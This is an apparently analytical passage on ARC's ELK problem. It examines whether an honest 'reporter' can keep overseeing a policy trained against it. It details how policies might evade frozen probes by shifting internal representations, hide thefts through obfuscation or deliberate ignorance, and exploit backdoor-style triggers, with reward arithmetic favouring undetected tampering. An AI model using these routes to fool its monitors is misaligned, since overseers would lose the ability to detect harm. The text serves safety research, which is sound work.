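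The loop also needs careful record-keeping. Some training systems collect behaviour and update the policy in parallel, so a batch of nights may come from a policy that is several updates old. Developers would have to score those nights using the old policy's recorded activations and the reporter built for that policy, because the newest reporter would be built to interpret a different policy's activations.

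### Between rebuilds

Rebuilding after every update would be slow, so developers would be tempted to do it less often. Suppose they rebuild every 100 updates, and 40 updates are enough to turn the axis so far that the reporter no longer notices tampering. For the remaining 60 updates, theft earns a reward of 1.0 a night and honest guarding earns 0.8, so training favours theft. The next rebuild exposes the thefts, their reward drops to zero, and training starts to reverse the tendency to steal that it had just reinforced.

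If those nights were simulated, the developers have only wasted some computation, but if they were real, the diamond has been stolen. If training stops just before a rebuild, the finished policy will steal diamonds, and the reporter will not have reported any of its thefts. At the very least, developers would have to rebuild the reporter after the last update and test the policy again before it guards anything valuable.

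Smaller steps would help if they limited how far each update turns the axis. In the toy example, the fixed reporter keeps detecting tampering until the axis has turned by about 53 degrees. If no update could turn it by more than 5 degrees, ten updates between rebuilds would be safe, since the reading would still be at least 0.64. An eleventh could bring it down to 0.57, below the threshold.

But developers usually keep steps small by penalizing changes in the policy's outputs, and the rotation doesn't change the outputs. The probe experiments included a penalty of this kind on ordinary requests, and the models still evaded the frozen probes. A useful limit would have to apply to the model's internal state. Developers would also need a guarantee that *E*(*M*) stays honest for every model whose internal state is within a known distance of *M*'s, which ARC's problem statement doesn't require.

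The developers could also reject updates on which the old and new reporters disagree. They would connect both *R*ₜ and *R*ₜ₊₁ to *M*ₜ₊₁ and run a set of test nights. If the old reporter answered "safe" where the new one answered "stolen", the update would have hidden a theft from the old reporter, and the developers could undo it. Comparing only consecutive reporters would miss a slow turn, because a 5-degree turn lowers the old reporter's reading from 1 to 0.996 and doesn't change its answer. The developers would also have to keep some older reporters for comparison.

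This test requires rebuilding the reporter before deciding whether to keep each update, so it saves no work. It would also reject harmless updates, because an old dictionary gives gibberish whenever the model reorganizes its knowledge, whatever the reason. A strict version might stop the policy from learning much.

If the old reporters were kept and any alarm from them was believed, a policy that honestly guards the diamond could lose reward just because an outdated reporter was reading the wrong nodes. Christiano and colleagues recommend something similar for practical use today, which is to train a varied set of reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails is probably simulating a human, so an alarm no human would have raised deserves attention. But that reasoning applies to reporters trained on the current model,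 not to outdated ones.

### What rebuilding costs

ARC's limit on training computation makes it a problem to rebuild the reporter often. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the model itself needs. In the discussion around ARC's prize, the hope was that training a reporter would take roughly 10% as much computation as training the predictor. Nobody has measured this, since no worst-case procedure exists.

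If each rebuild takes a fraction *f* of the compute used to train the predictor, *n* rebuilds add *nf* times that compute. At 10%, twenty rebuilds from scratch take twice as much compute as training the predictor, tripling the project's total. The table compares this with a scheme in which the first reporter takes 10% and each later one, adapted from the last, takes 0.5%, an invented figure.

| Reporters built | All from scratch | Later ones adapted from the last |
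|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × predictor | 0.1 × predictor |
| 20 | 2 × predictor | 0.2 × predictor |
| 1,000 | 100 × predictor | 5.1 × predictor |

Twenty rebuilds aren't many for a training run with thousands of updates. A developer who needed a safe policy might pay three times as much for training, but ARC worries about competitors who wouldn't. For twenty rebuilds from scratch to add only 10% to the total cost, each run of the elicitation procedure would have to cost 0.5% as much as the original training.

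The reporter may need to be rebuilt even when the model's parameters never change. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that trains a small special-purpose model for each new situation to help make its forecast. The small model may have latent knowledge of its own, stored differently each time, so an honest reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem for every input. They think the extra time is tolerable if solving ELK takes little time compared with learning, which the predictor already has to do. They are less sure how to make the small model's reporter honest.

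### Starting from the last reporter

If the model has changed only a little, most of what the old reporter learned should still be right, and a short round of training might fix the rest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained its updated probes this way, continuing from their current weights for a set number of steps after each change to the model and using the same labelled examples throughout. The paper's main results come from these probes, so starting from the last reporter can be good enough to improve a model's behaviour.

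Whether a worst-case guarantee would survive depends on its proof. If the proof showed that the honest reporter is the unique minimum of some loss, and that training reaches this minimum from any starting point, then training could start from the previous reporter, provided it continued until it reached the minimum. But if the proof relied on how gradient descent behaves from a fresh start, for instance that it finds simple reporters before complicated ones, it would no longer apply to a reporter that had been through a hundred rounds of repairs.

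There is some reason to expect the errors to accumulate in one direction, because when the model changes, a direct translator begins to make mistakes and needs repair, while a human simulator needs none. During each repair, training can replace some of the translation with simulation. The simulated part does equally well on every case people can check, and later changes to the model don't disturb it. A long series of repairs could therefore turn an honest reporter into a human simulator without any visible rise in its training loss, whereas a reporter rebuilt from scratch wouldn't carry over the simulation introduced by earlier repairs.

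Reusing a model between training steps may sometimes be necessary for a method to work. ARC's method for penalizing reporters that work with many predictors involves training an alternative predictor, to see how easily another one could fit the reporter's answers. Christiano and colleagues would keep improving the same alternative from step to step, partly to save computation. They also think the method would be incorrect if it started over at each step, because the reporter could lower its own loss by making the search for an alternative intractable. They suggest that a real algorithm would have to look at how much the reporter helps to compress each step of training, rather than only the end result. If a solution of that kind ever worked, it might involve following the model through its training.

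ARC's honesty test applies only to the model at the end of training. Training the model and its reporter together from the beginning seems well suited to a changing policy, but a procedure that does this could pass the test and still produce dishonest reporters midway through training, and those reporters would set the reward. Training against the reporter therefore requires either a procedure that works on any snapshot of the policy or a guarantee that holds throughout training.

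Developers might compromise by making cheap repairs most of the time and occasionally rebuilding the reporter from scratch. If the rebuilt reporter's answers differed from the repaired one's, they would go back to the last policy that had passed a full check. With the same made-up prices, four full rebuilds and sixteen repairs would add 48% to the cost of the predictor. The rewards given between full rebuilds would still have no guarantee.

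### When the reward never updates the predictor

The original SmartVault avoids most of this overhead because its search never changes the predictor. The owners can build one reporter, incur the 10% overhead once, and use the reporter on a billion plans. The search may still find plans that exploit the predictor's mistakes, but it can't rotate the axis. A learned planner would change during training, so a reporter that covers it would need to be rebuilt as training continues.

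The predictor will change, though, if it needs retraining on increasingly sophisticated plans. Christiano and colleagues leave aside the complications of retraining, which they don't think change any of the dynamics they discuss. That seems fair, since they are asking whether training finds an honest reporter at all. But a fixed reporter's guarantee lasts only until the predictor is next retrained.

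Retraining the predictor can break a dictionary even though it doesn't favour changes that mislead the reporter. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tests how well linear probes detect hallucinations (answers the model has made up) after ordinary fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of a language model. Detection improved on the TriviaQA question set but got worse on NQ-Open, which the paper takes as a sign that the model's internal representations had shifted.

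So the owners should rebuild the reporter after each round of predictor training, before the search uses the new forecasts. Otherwise, the search could select plans that the outdated reporter reports on incorrectly. The number of rebuilds would depend on how often the owners retrain the predictor, not on how long they optimize the plans. If each rebuild took 10% of the compute used to train the original predictor, five rebuilds would take 50%.

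## Whether the promise covers models trained against the reporter

Rebuilding the reporter after every update helps only if the elicitation procedure works on the policy that update produced. The guarantee covers only models in the class *K*, and a policy trained against the reporter for thousands of updates may no longer be in *K*.

### A loss that depends on its own solution

ARC states the problem for an architecture, loss and optimization algorithm that are fixed before work on a solution begins. But if the reporter's answers determine the reward, the loss depends on the reporter, and nobody can build the reporter until training on that loss has produced a model.

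The SmartVault's owners could try to avoid the circularity by working in rounds. They train a policy on footage alone, build a reporter for it and freeze that reporter. They then train a new policy on reward from the frozen reporter, build a reporter for the new policy, and repeat the process. Each round is an ordinary ELK problem with a loss specified in advance, so a solution applies to every round.

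The rounds may never settle, though. In the earlier example, policy A guards the diamond and earns 0.8, while B and C knowingly steal it and earn 1.0 if nobody notices. The rounds could fail to settle if the reporter for B misreads C and the reporter for C misreads B.

| Round | Reporter that sets the reward | A | B | C | Policy that training selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | B (by chance) |
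| 2 | Built for B | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | C |
| 3 | Built for C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | B |

After that, the last two rounds repeat forever. Every reporter is honest about the policy the owners built it for, so the guarantee never fails. The owners learn each time that their new policy steals, but training never selects A.

Scoring each policy with its own reporter stops the cycle, because B and C then both earn 0. Write θ for the policy's parameters, *r* for the footage reward and *E* for the elicitation procedure. Training now maximizes

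*J*(θ) = the average over nights of *r* × [*E*(*M*_θ) answers "safe"],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The procedure *E* is now part of the objective. If *E* works on any set of parameters, however they came about, *J* is just an expensive function to evaluate. But ARC's problem statement also allows a solution designed around one particular loss. With a solution like that, *E* depends on *J* and *J* depends on *E*, and a guarantee for some earlier loss doesn't carry over.

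A guarantee that included the circularity would have to cover the joint training of policies and reporters. For example, the guarantee might be that, for a given architecture, footage reward and optimizer, training produces policies *M*₀, *M*₁, … and reporters *R*₀, *R*₁, … such that every *R*ₜ is honest about *M*ₜ, even though earlier reporters' answers helped to shape *M*ₜ. This differs from a guarantee about a finished model supplied in advance.

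ARC's condition on the original loss would also need rewriting. It requires the finished model to do about as well on the original task as the unaligned benchmark. In the example, the benchmark is a thief that earns 1.0 on footage, so a process that reliably produced A, which earns 0.8, would fail. The owners could limit the comparison to policies that satisfy an honest reporter, but then the standard would depend on the solution too.

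Induction over training updates may not prove the joint guarantee, because a small update to the policy can require a large change to the translation. The proof would start with a simple policy that is easy to translate and assume that each update needs only a small correction. Some entrants in a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed something similar for a series of increasingly powerful predictors. ARC replied that a predictor can acquire a second, quite different way of predicting, which at first contributes very little to its forecasts. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, a predictor might first track single cells and later also track gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. The honest reporter then needs a complete translation for the second mode at once. Adding a human simulator for that mode may be simpler, which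 leaves a reporter that translates some of the model's knowledge and covers the rest with what a person would believe. A policy trained against that reporter would get more reward if it tracked its thefts in the second mode.

### Why the promise seems to cover this pressure

ARC aims to get honest answers no matter how gradient descent shapes the model. Taken literally, that includes models trained on rewards that include the reporter's answers, and the problem statement already extends to reinforcement learning agents. Christiano and colleagues also introduce ELK as a way to keep optimizing just as hard without giving the AI an incentive to undermine the sensors, which suggests they expected the reporter to face optimization.

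The rules of the builder-breaker game support this reading better than the wording does. A breaker has to describe a consistent set of internals for the model, but doesn't have to say which loss produced them. If training against the reporter could produce a model that defeats a strategy, the breaker could have described that model from the start. So a strategy that survives every possible breaker would also survive any model that such training could produce.

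But the builder's objections to a breaker's story may rely on the original loss. For example, the builder might argue that a predictor would never scramble its record of the diamond, since scrambling doesn't improve its forecasts. That argument is reasonable for a predictor, but it fails for a policy that earns more when the reporter can't read the record. So any step of a proof that relies on training not producing a certain kind of model needs rechecking once the reporter's answers enter the reward.

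ARC's penalty on complexity shows how this could go wrong. The breaker defeated it by making the predictor so large that the honest dictionary became more complicated than a human simulator. In a predictor, this change would be accidental, but training a policy against the reporter would reward it, because the penalty would start to select human simulators, which approve thefts that fool people. Training would in effect search for the breaker's counterexamples. This could defeat a solution that only makes such counterexamples unlikely, but not a true worst-case solution, which has none.

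### What ARC put aside

ARC's counterexamples mostly concern passive predictors, which are trained only to forecast well. Apart from one appendix, the later parts of the ELK report deal with ontology identification, the problem of matching the model's categories to human ones. Christiano and colleagues tentatively name learned optimization as the other main difficulty, where a trained model itself learns or plans in a way that creates a further ELK problem inside it.

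They write that they have "very little idea how hard" ELK will be for such models. It might be straightforward once someone solves ontology identification, or most of the difficulty might remain. They can't say whether ontology identification is 50% or 5% of what remains. They also list the incentives of powerful optimizers among the subjects they aren't working on.

They chose this order because a solution for learned optimizers will probably build on one for simpler models, and the harder case is difficult to work on without it. But they are sceptical of research that assumes away one of the two problems to concentrate on the other, because important difficulties could fall between them. Anyone who applied a guarantee proved for passive predictors to a capable policy would be making that kind of assumption.

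The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later writing gives little reason to leave such policies out of *K*. *Competing with sampling* considers a learned detector that estimates how likely a model's output is to be catastrophic, and warns that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. *Returning to ARC* raises the possibility that very capable models will game their training however developers set it up. If so, a guarantee limited to models that don't aim at the reward would exclude the models for which it matters most.

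### Inner models and scratch space

Christiano and colleagues expect a model that makes logical deductions to pose much the same problem as one that updates a Bayes net, since a translator could still learn what its statements mean. A special problem arises when the model's internal reasoning builds something new that has latent knowledge of its own.

In one of their cases, the predictor trains a small model for each forecast, so the reporter has a small ELK problem to solve every time. The reporter might instead take a shortcut, which they call the meta-human-simulator. It would use ordinary gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a person would, and then pass on those answers. Researchers accept the extra work of using ELK because they want honest answers, but the outer reporter's training loss may not reward that work.

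In another case, the model has a scratch space, which could be as simple as pen and paper, and uses an inner model to choose what to do there to get a low loss. Knowledge can then build up in both the inner model and any algorithm that the scratch space runs, so one ELK problem becomes two smaller ones. A realistic system might have many places where knowledge builds up, with no clear borders between them. In an extreme version, the model designs a new AI quite unlike a neural network and runs it on a computer. Christiano and colleagues would rely on future people and AI systems to align such an AI, provided that today's methods leave those AI systems motivated to work on it.

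Christiano and colleagues suggest a few ways to deal with inner models. Developers could search directly for the inner model, in a form that people can use, and apply ELK to it. They could instead require a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that the answer came from a sound method of elicitation. For example, it could show that the answer is the output of the fastest function that does well on the training questions. The original method might also work on the inner model unchanged. Christiano and colleagues doubt this for models that plan, because a capable one could probably tell when an input would never appear in training, and might behave quite differently there.

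Training pressure could push knowledge into these places without any plan to hide it. Suppose the elicitation procedure covers everything the vault's main network computes, but not the programs the network writes. A thief policy that tracks the diamond in its own activations is caught and earns 0. Another policy writes a short program that follows the robber's hand and switches the camera to old footage at the right moment. If the program fails one night in twenty, this policy earns 0.95, while honest guarding earns 0.8, so training favours the policy that writes the program.

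The guarantee applies here only if *M* includes the program. If it does, *M* contains the knowledge of the theft, and the elicitation procedure has to find it. If *M* includes only the network, it may contain only the knowledge that running the program earns reward, and the reporter can answer "safe" without violating the guarantee. The developers therefore have to define *M* to include every place where the system can compute or store anything. That may be feasible for one scratch file, but it becomes much harder if the policy can rent a server or give the job to another AI.

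### Knowledge that nobody can feasibly extract

Even if the boundary is in the right place, an honest reporter might take far too long to run. Or a fast, honest reporter might exist, but with no fast way to find it. A useful elicitation procedure has to avoid both problems for every model in *K*.

Simple encryption wouldn't be enough to hide a theft. A policy could encrypt the diamond's location, but it would have to contain the key to use that location, and a good elicitation procedure could copy how the policy decrypts it. The theft would stay hidden only if the policy's own workings were unreadable too. Cryptographers use the term obfuscation for making a program unreadable without changing what it does.

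In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest, some entrants proposed to recognize human simulators by how easily they could be adapted to predict human behaviour. ARC countered with an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers but can't practically be adapted to anything else. If human simulation is much simpler than honest translation, the obfuscated version can still be simpler than honest translation, so training may still select it.

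In that counterexample, only the reporter is obfuscated. The predictor's knowledge is as readable as before, an honest translator still exists, and a better penalty might still select it. If the policy itself is obfuscated, there may be no honest reporter that runs in a reasonable time, and then no penalty can help. Hiding the policy's knowledge is also likely to reduce its performance, since it must do its job with scrambled internals. In the SmartVault, training would favour the scrambled thief as long as this reduction stayed below 0.2, as with the ignorant policy D.

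Something similar might happen without deliberate scrambling. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether one can always tell which of two very different mechanisms produced a model's output. Its best example of how this could fail is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number *n* passes the test if, for a randomly chosen whole number *a* smaller than *n*, dividing *a*ⁿ by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*.

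Primes always pass and most other numbers fail, but a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, so 561 passes the test. If someone used this test to search for a large prime with some extra property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, they might well end up with a Carmichael number.

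A model usually predicts normal footage because the diamond is safe, just as a number usually passes the test because it is prime. Tampering corresponds to a Carmichael number, which passes for a different reason. The model's computation might not contain anything that distinguishes tampering from a safe diamond.

This isn't a real counterexample, since mathematicians have better tests that catch Carmichael numbers. But those tests are somewhat more complicated, and people used Fermat's for a long time before they had them. Gradient descent might likewise find the predictor without finding the test that separates tampering from success. ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell them apart. Even so, the post gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule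 out sensor tampering. The post calls the approaches in the ELK report "complete non-starters" if tampering can be indistinguishable from success, because a loss that rewards honesty can't make gradient descent learn a distinction that no efficient algorithm can draw.

The guarantee would still hold if a model like this doesn't know about the tampering. The Alignment Research Center grants that this is a natural way to describe the model, but warns against using a word as vague as "know" to exclude failures by definition. The description also fits an obfuscated policy less well, because a policy that uses the diamond's location to time its theft has the information in a usable form, even though outsiders can't access it.

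Telling mechanisms apart was one of three steps in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan for ELK at the time. Researchers would first have to find an explanation of the model's behaviour specific enough to compare new cases with. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding this explanation the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be tractable.

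### What ARC has proved about hidden triggers

ARC's firmest results on hidden behaviour concern backdoors, changes that make a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* that answers 0 or 1. The attacker then receives a random trigger *x*\* and produces a second function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender is given either *f* and a random input or *f*\* and the trigger, with a full description of the function, and has to say which function it is.

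With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − *d*ε, up to a constant factor on *d*ε, and never less than one half. ε is the share of inputs the backdoor affects, and *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of functions is. So the defender nearly always wins if ε is small enough.

A defender with a realistic amount of computing power may do no better than a coin toss. The paper proves this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of simple logic gates whose number doesn't grow too fast with input length. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that there is an efficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that any two of similar size that behave identically can't be told apart in practice.

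The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates it to make *f*. To make *f*\*, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which works on every input except the trigger and gives no usable hint about the right answer there. The attacker then hard-codes a wrong answer for the trigger and obfuscates the result. If the hard-coded answer were right, the program would behave exactly like *f*, so the defender couldn't tell the two apart. Because the punctured key gives no usable hint, the defender can't tell the wrong answer from the right one either, and so can't tell *f*\* from *f*.

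In this construction ε is 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The defender's description therefore contains the needed information, but no polynomial-time method can use it.

The theorem is about this game, not ELK, but it suggests a limit on how wide *K* can be. Suppose someone asks a reporter whether the circuit treats the current input as an exception. An efficient procedure would give nearly the same mix of answers for the trigger in *f*\* as for an ordinary input in *f*, so it would have to be wrong about one of them fairly often. If the circuit's built-in exception counts as knowledge, then no efficient elicitation procedure can be honest about every polynomial-size circuit. This could matter even for narrow elicitation, which asks about diamonds rather than exceptions in a circuit, because a policy could use the same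 kind of exception to decide when to switch the camera.

In the backdoor paper, Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in some looser sense. Training against a reporter rewards unreadable thefts, but it gives no partial reward for getting closer to one. If a policy's theft is partly obfuscated but the elicitation procedure can still read it, the policy earns 0, the same as if the theft were easy to read. Training would have to reach an unreadable theft for some unrelated reason before the reward could reinforce it. One such policy in a large batch might be enough, because it would earn 1.0.

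Developers also have more information than the defender in the game. Anyone with the original, unpunctured key could easily find the trigger by computing the right answer and comparing. A developer who has kept the training data and every intermediate version of the policy may have something just as useful. The paper suggests studying games in which the defender gets more of this information. Even where the theorem rules out an elicitation procedure that uses only the finished model, one that also uses the training history might succeed.

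### How wide to make the class

The paper's results for different classes show what widening *K* could cost.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to run one tree |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Open question |
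| All circuits of polynomial size | No, if the cryptographic assumptions hold |

For learnable classes, the defender learns several fresh copies of the function from samples and takes a vote among them to decide the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that this helps little with alignment, because the worry there is that learning itself produced the bad behaviour.

The method for decision trees uses how the function reached its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a one in 2²⁰ chance of reaching any particular leaf at depth 20 or more, so it reaches some such leaf less than 0.1% of the time. If the backdoor may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, the trigger must reach a leaf at depth 20 or more in either the original tree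 or the altered one, since otherwise the change would affect too many other inputs. A random trigger rarely gets that deep in the original tree, so an input that reaches a very deep leaf is good evidence of a backdoor.

This sort of method might transfer to a policy trained against a reporter, because it looks for the mechanism and doesn't rely on a second round of learning. But neural networks are much harder to read than decision trees. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, also favours looking inside models, to estimate the chance of rare catastrophic behaviour. The language models in his team's experiments had one to four layers.

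The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) more recent progress also concerns narrow classes. One of its best results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights, more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. ARC says the error is small on average over possible settings of the weights. But a policy trained against a reporter for thousands of updates isn't a random setting of the weights, so a small average error is only weak evidence that the error would be small for that policy.

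If *K* contains every model that a large network could represent, it includes whatever training against the reporter produces, so the second premise holds. But *K* then probably includes obfuscated models too, and there may be no efficient procedure that works on all of them. Restricting *K* to models that a procedure can read makes the guarantee easier to achieve, but somebody then has to show that training stays inside *K*.

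The developers could test each new policy and reject any that had left the class. The Alignment Research Center suggests something similar for the case where mechanisms are hard to distinguish. Developers would design a method that works as long as the AI understands what is going on, and then keep checking that it does. But rejecting policies that fail the test would make training favour any unreadable policy that wrongly passed, so the test would need its own worst-case guarantee.

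Developers could instead use an architecture that can represent only readable models. Training then couldn't leave *K*, but the policy might be much less capable than an unrestricted one, and so fail ARC's condition on the original loss.

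## Evasion by not knowing

A policy can still earn its reward by not knowing about a theft, as policy D did in the four-policy example, even if the developers rebuild the reporter after every update and the guarantee covers every model that training produces. So the argument for a worst-case reporter depends on whether training preserves a policy's knowledge of the harm it does.

### When a model counts as knowing

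Two of the signs that Christiano and colleagues use to judge whether a model knew better than it answered came up earlier, but their full list is longer. Suppose a model answers "safe" when the diamond has gone. The case that it knew better is strong if all of these hold:

- The question is about something definite in the world and has one sensible reading, both here and in the relevant training examples.
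- "Safe" and "stolen" are very different answers.
- The theft has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people talk about diamonds and thefts, and would answer correctly where people could judge the answer, if that lowered its loss.
- The theft matters to the loss, because the best output depends on whether it happened.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the theft, and the model has a lower loss because of this.
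- In this particular case, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would if the diamond were safe, thanks to that same feature.

They don't claim that a model needs every sign to know something, and they allow that a model might show them all and still not really know. But the signs that involve the loss are the important ones here, because training works by lowering the loss. Training tends to keep a feature that tracks the theft if the feature lowers the loss, but a feature that makes no difference to the loss may fade or never form.

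Kumar considers defining knowledge so that a predictor knows a fact if there is a mechanistic explanation of its outputs that starts from that fact in its model of the world. He objects that this seems to solve ELK by definition, since one could then just search for such explanations and compare them. But even under this definition, a predictor doesn't know about a theft that plays no part in explaining its outputs.

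### What ignorance costs a predictor

A predictor usually needs information about tampering because tampering changes the footage. Suppose a robber is about to take the diamond, and there is a 0.5 probability that somebody has tampered with the camera. If somebody has, the camera will show the diamond afterwards with probability 0.99. Otherwise, it will probably show an empty pedestal, with only a 0.05 probability of showing a diamond.

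A standard loss for forecasts is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, measured in units called nats. The loss is 0.01 nats if the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.99, and 3 nats if the probability was 0.05.

A predictor that knows about the tampering can forecast 0.99 or 0.05 as appropriate, while one that doesn't has to forecast their average, 0.52, every time.

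| Predictor | Forecast if somebody tampered | Forecast if nobody did | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which case holds | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.13 nats |
| Doesn't know | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 nats |

Before rounding, the difference is 0.57 nats per forecast. That is large enough to show up clearly in the training loss, and gradient descent would strongly favor a feature that tracks tampering.

Failing to recognize tampering adds much less to a predictor's average loss if tampering is rare. The increase is only 0.028 nats per forecast if tampering happens once in a hundred robberies, and 0.003 if it happens once in a thousand, though each missed case still adds roughly 3 nats. A network with limited capacity might do better to use that capacity on something more common, like the weather outside the vault. Retraining on plans that tamper more often would raise the average loss again, so a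 predictor that is retrained as its planner changes is less likely to remain unable to recognize tampering.

A more serious problem is that not knowing a fact raises the predictor's loss only if the fact affects the forecast. Suppose somebody has already put the camera on a permanent fake feed, which shows the diamond with probability 0.99 whether or not the real one is still there. The right forecast is 0.99 in both cases, so knowing where the real diamond is reduces the loss by exactly 0 nats. The predictor in *Is ELK enough?* that reuses its one diamond variable for the fake diamond is in this situation.

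Christiano and colleagues imagine a less contrived version, in which an AI makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas and societies behave. Those principles might not involve what any individual wants or believes. In their example, one could still translate the principles into predictions about individuals, so the information is present in some form. But the loss doesn't require the AI to have worked out what happens to a particular person if that person doesn't affect what it has to predict.

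### A thief with one parameter

A policy trained only by reward can learn which actions earn reward by trying them, without having to predict what the camera will show.

Suppose the SmartVault has a control panel with two settings. With the panel off, robbers take the diamond in plain view on one night in five, so the average reward is 0.8. With the panel on, the camera plays old footage all night. Robbers still come one night in five, but nobody sees them. Somebody notices the old footage on one night in twenty, so the average reward is 0.95.

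Let the policy have a single parameter, *x*, and turn the panel on with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its average reward is

*J* = 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.95*p*,

and the slope of *J* with respect to *x* is 0.15*p*(1 − *p*), which is always positive. Training therefore keeps raising *x* until the policy almost always plays old footage. The policy never learns that there is a camera, let alone a diamond, because all it stores is one number.

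This policy fails the test of having a feature that tracks the theft, since *x* is the same whether or not there is a robbery. The theft still affects the reward slightly. A policy that predicted each robbery could play old footage only on those nights and avoid the risk of getting caught on the others. It would earn 1 on four nights in five and 0.95 on the fifth, averaging 0.99.

If the owners now add a perfectly honest reporter and withhold the reward whenever it reports a theft, the ranking changes:

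| Policy | Footage alone | Footage and honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the panel off | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Knows of robberies and hides only those | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Plays old footage every night, knows nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding the reporter shifts training from favouring the policy that knows what it is hiding to favouring the one that doesn't. This assumes the reporter answers "safe" when the policy has no relevant information, which the guarantee allows. The reporter is honest throughout, but its presence lowers the reward for policies that know about thefts.

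Trial and error can find more than very simple plans if each correct step raises the reward. Suppose a successful fake takes twenty steps in the right order, with ten options at each step. If only the complete plan earned reward, blind trial would have almost no chance of finding it among the 10²⁰ possible sequences, though a policy that understood cameras could work most of it out in advance. But if each correct step raised the reward a little, the policy could learn one step at a time, and trying every option at every step would take at most 200 trials, ignoring noise. Evasion without knowledge is therefore most plausible where reward improves gradually, and developers often try to design rewards that way because it speeds up training.

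Many present-day agents also start as language models and know a great deal about cameras and theft before they earn any reward, so the one-parameter thief is a poor picture of them. But an agent can know what a camera is without knowing that this switch fools this camera. A capable agent could press the switch by habit, without connecting it to what it learned from text.

### What capable agents have to know

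*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theorem Conant and Ashby published in 1970 shows much less than people tend to think. The theorem is the basis for an old claim in control theory that anything good at controlling a system must in some sense be a model of that system. It shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic. The "model" it contains could be a constant rule that takes the same action in every state, as the panel that plays old footage every night does.

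Richens and colleagues prove something stronger. They consider an agent that takes instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one", and does nearly as well as possible on a varied set of them. Let *n* be the largest number of successive subgoals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Then one can work out from its choices alone how the environment behaves. If *P* is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, the estimate is off by at most

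√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent goals it can achieve in two ways and observes which way it attempts. A competent agent picks the way more likely to succeed, so the method can closely estimate the probability from enough of these choices. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

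This is good evidence against the idea that a broadly capable agent could succeed by habit alone, but it is weak for rare events, which matter most in the vault. For an agent with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.04, the error bound is 0.10 when *P* is 0.5, which still gives a useful estimate. When *P* is 0.01, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent's choices may be consistent with the event never happening. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions. A certain move breaking the camera may be one of these.

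They also prove that the result fails for myopic agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. The one-parameter thief, which makes one choice a night for one fixed reward, is much more like a myopic agent than like one that can follow long and varied instructions.

The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes in full, which excludes a vault where the theft doesn't show on camera. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, and they make no claim about what an agent knows in any deeper sense. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recoverable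 from a randomized agent is worse. The extension helps, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent tracks a difference that never affects its observations or any goal it has to meet. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

So whether an agent needs to track the real diamond depends on its range of tasks. It needs to if it sometimes has to fetch the diamond and take it to a jeweller, but not if it only ever has to produce good footage.

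Changing the environment might also help. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that an agent which stays optimal however its environment shifts must have learned the environment's true causal structure. In their example, an AI that answers questions about the weather learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed. To stay accurate, it must stop relying on the gauge and use its other evidence. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to new environments in this way takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

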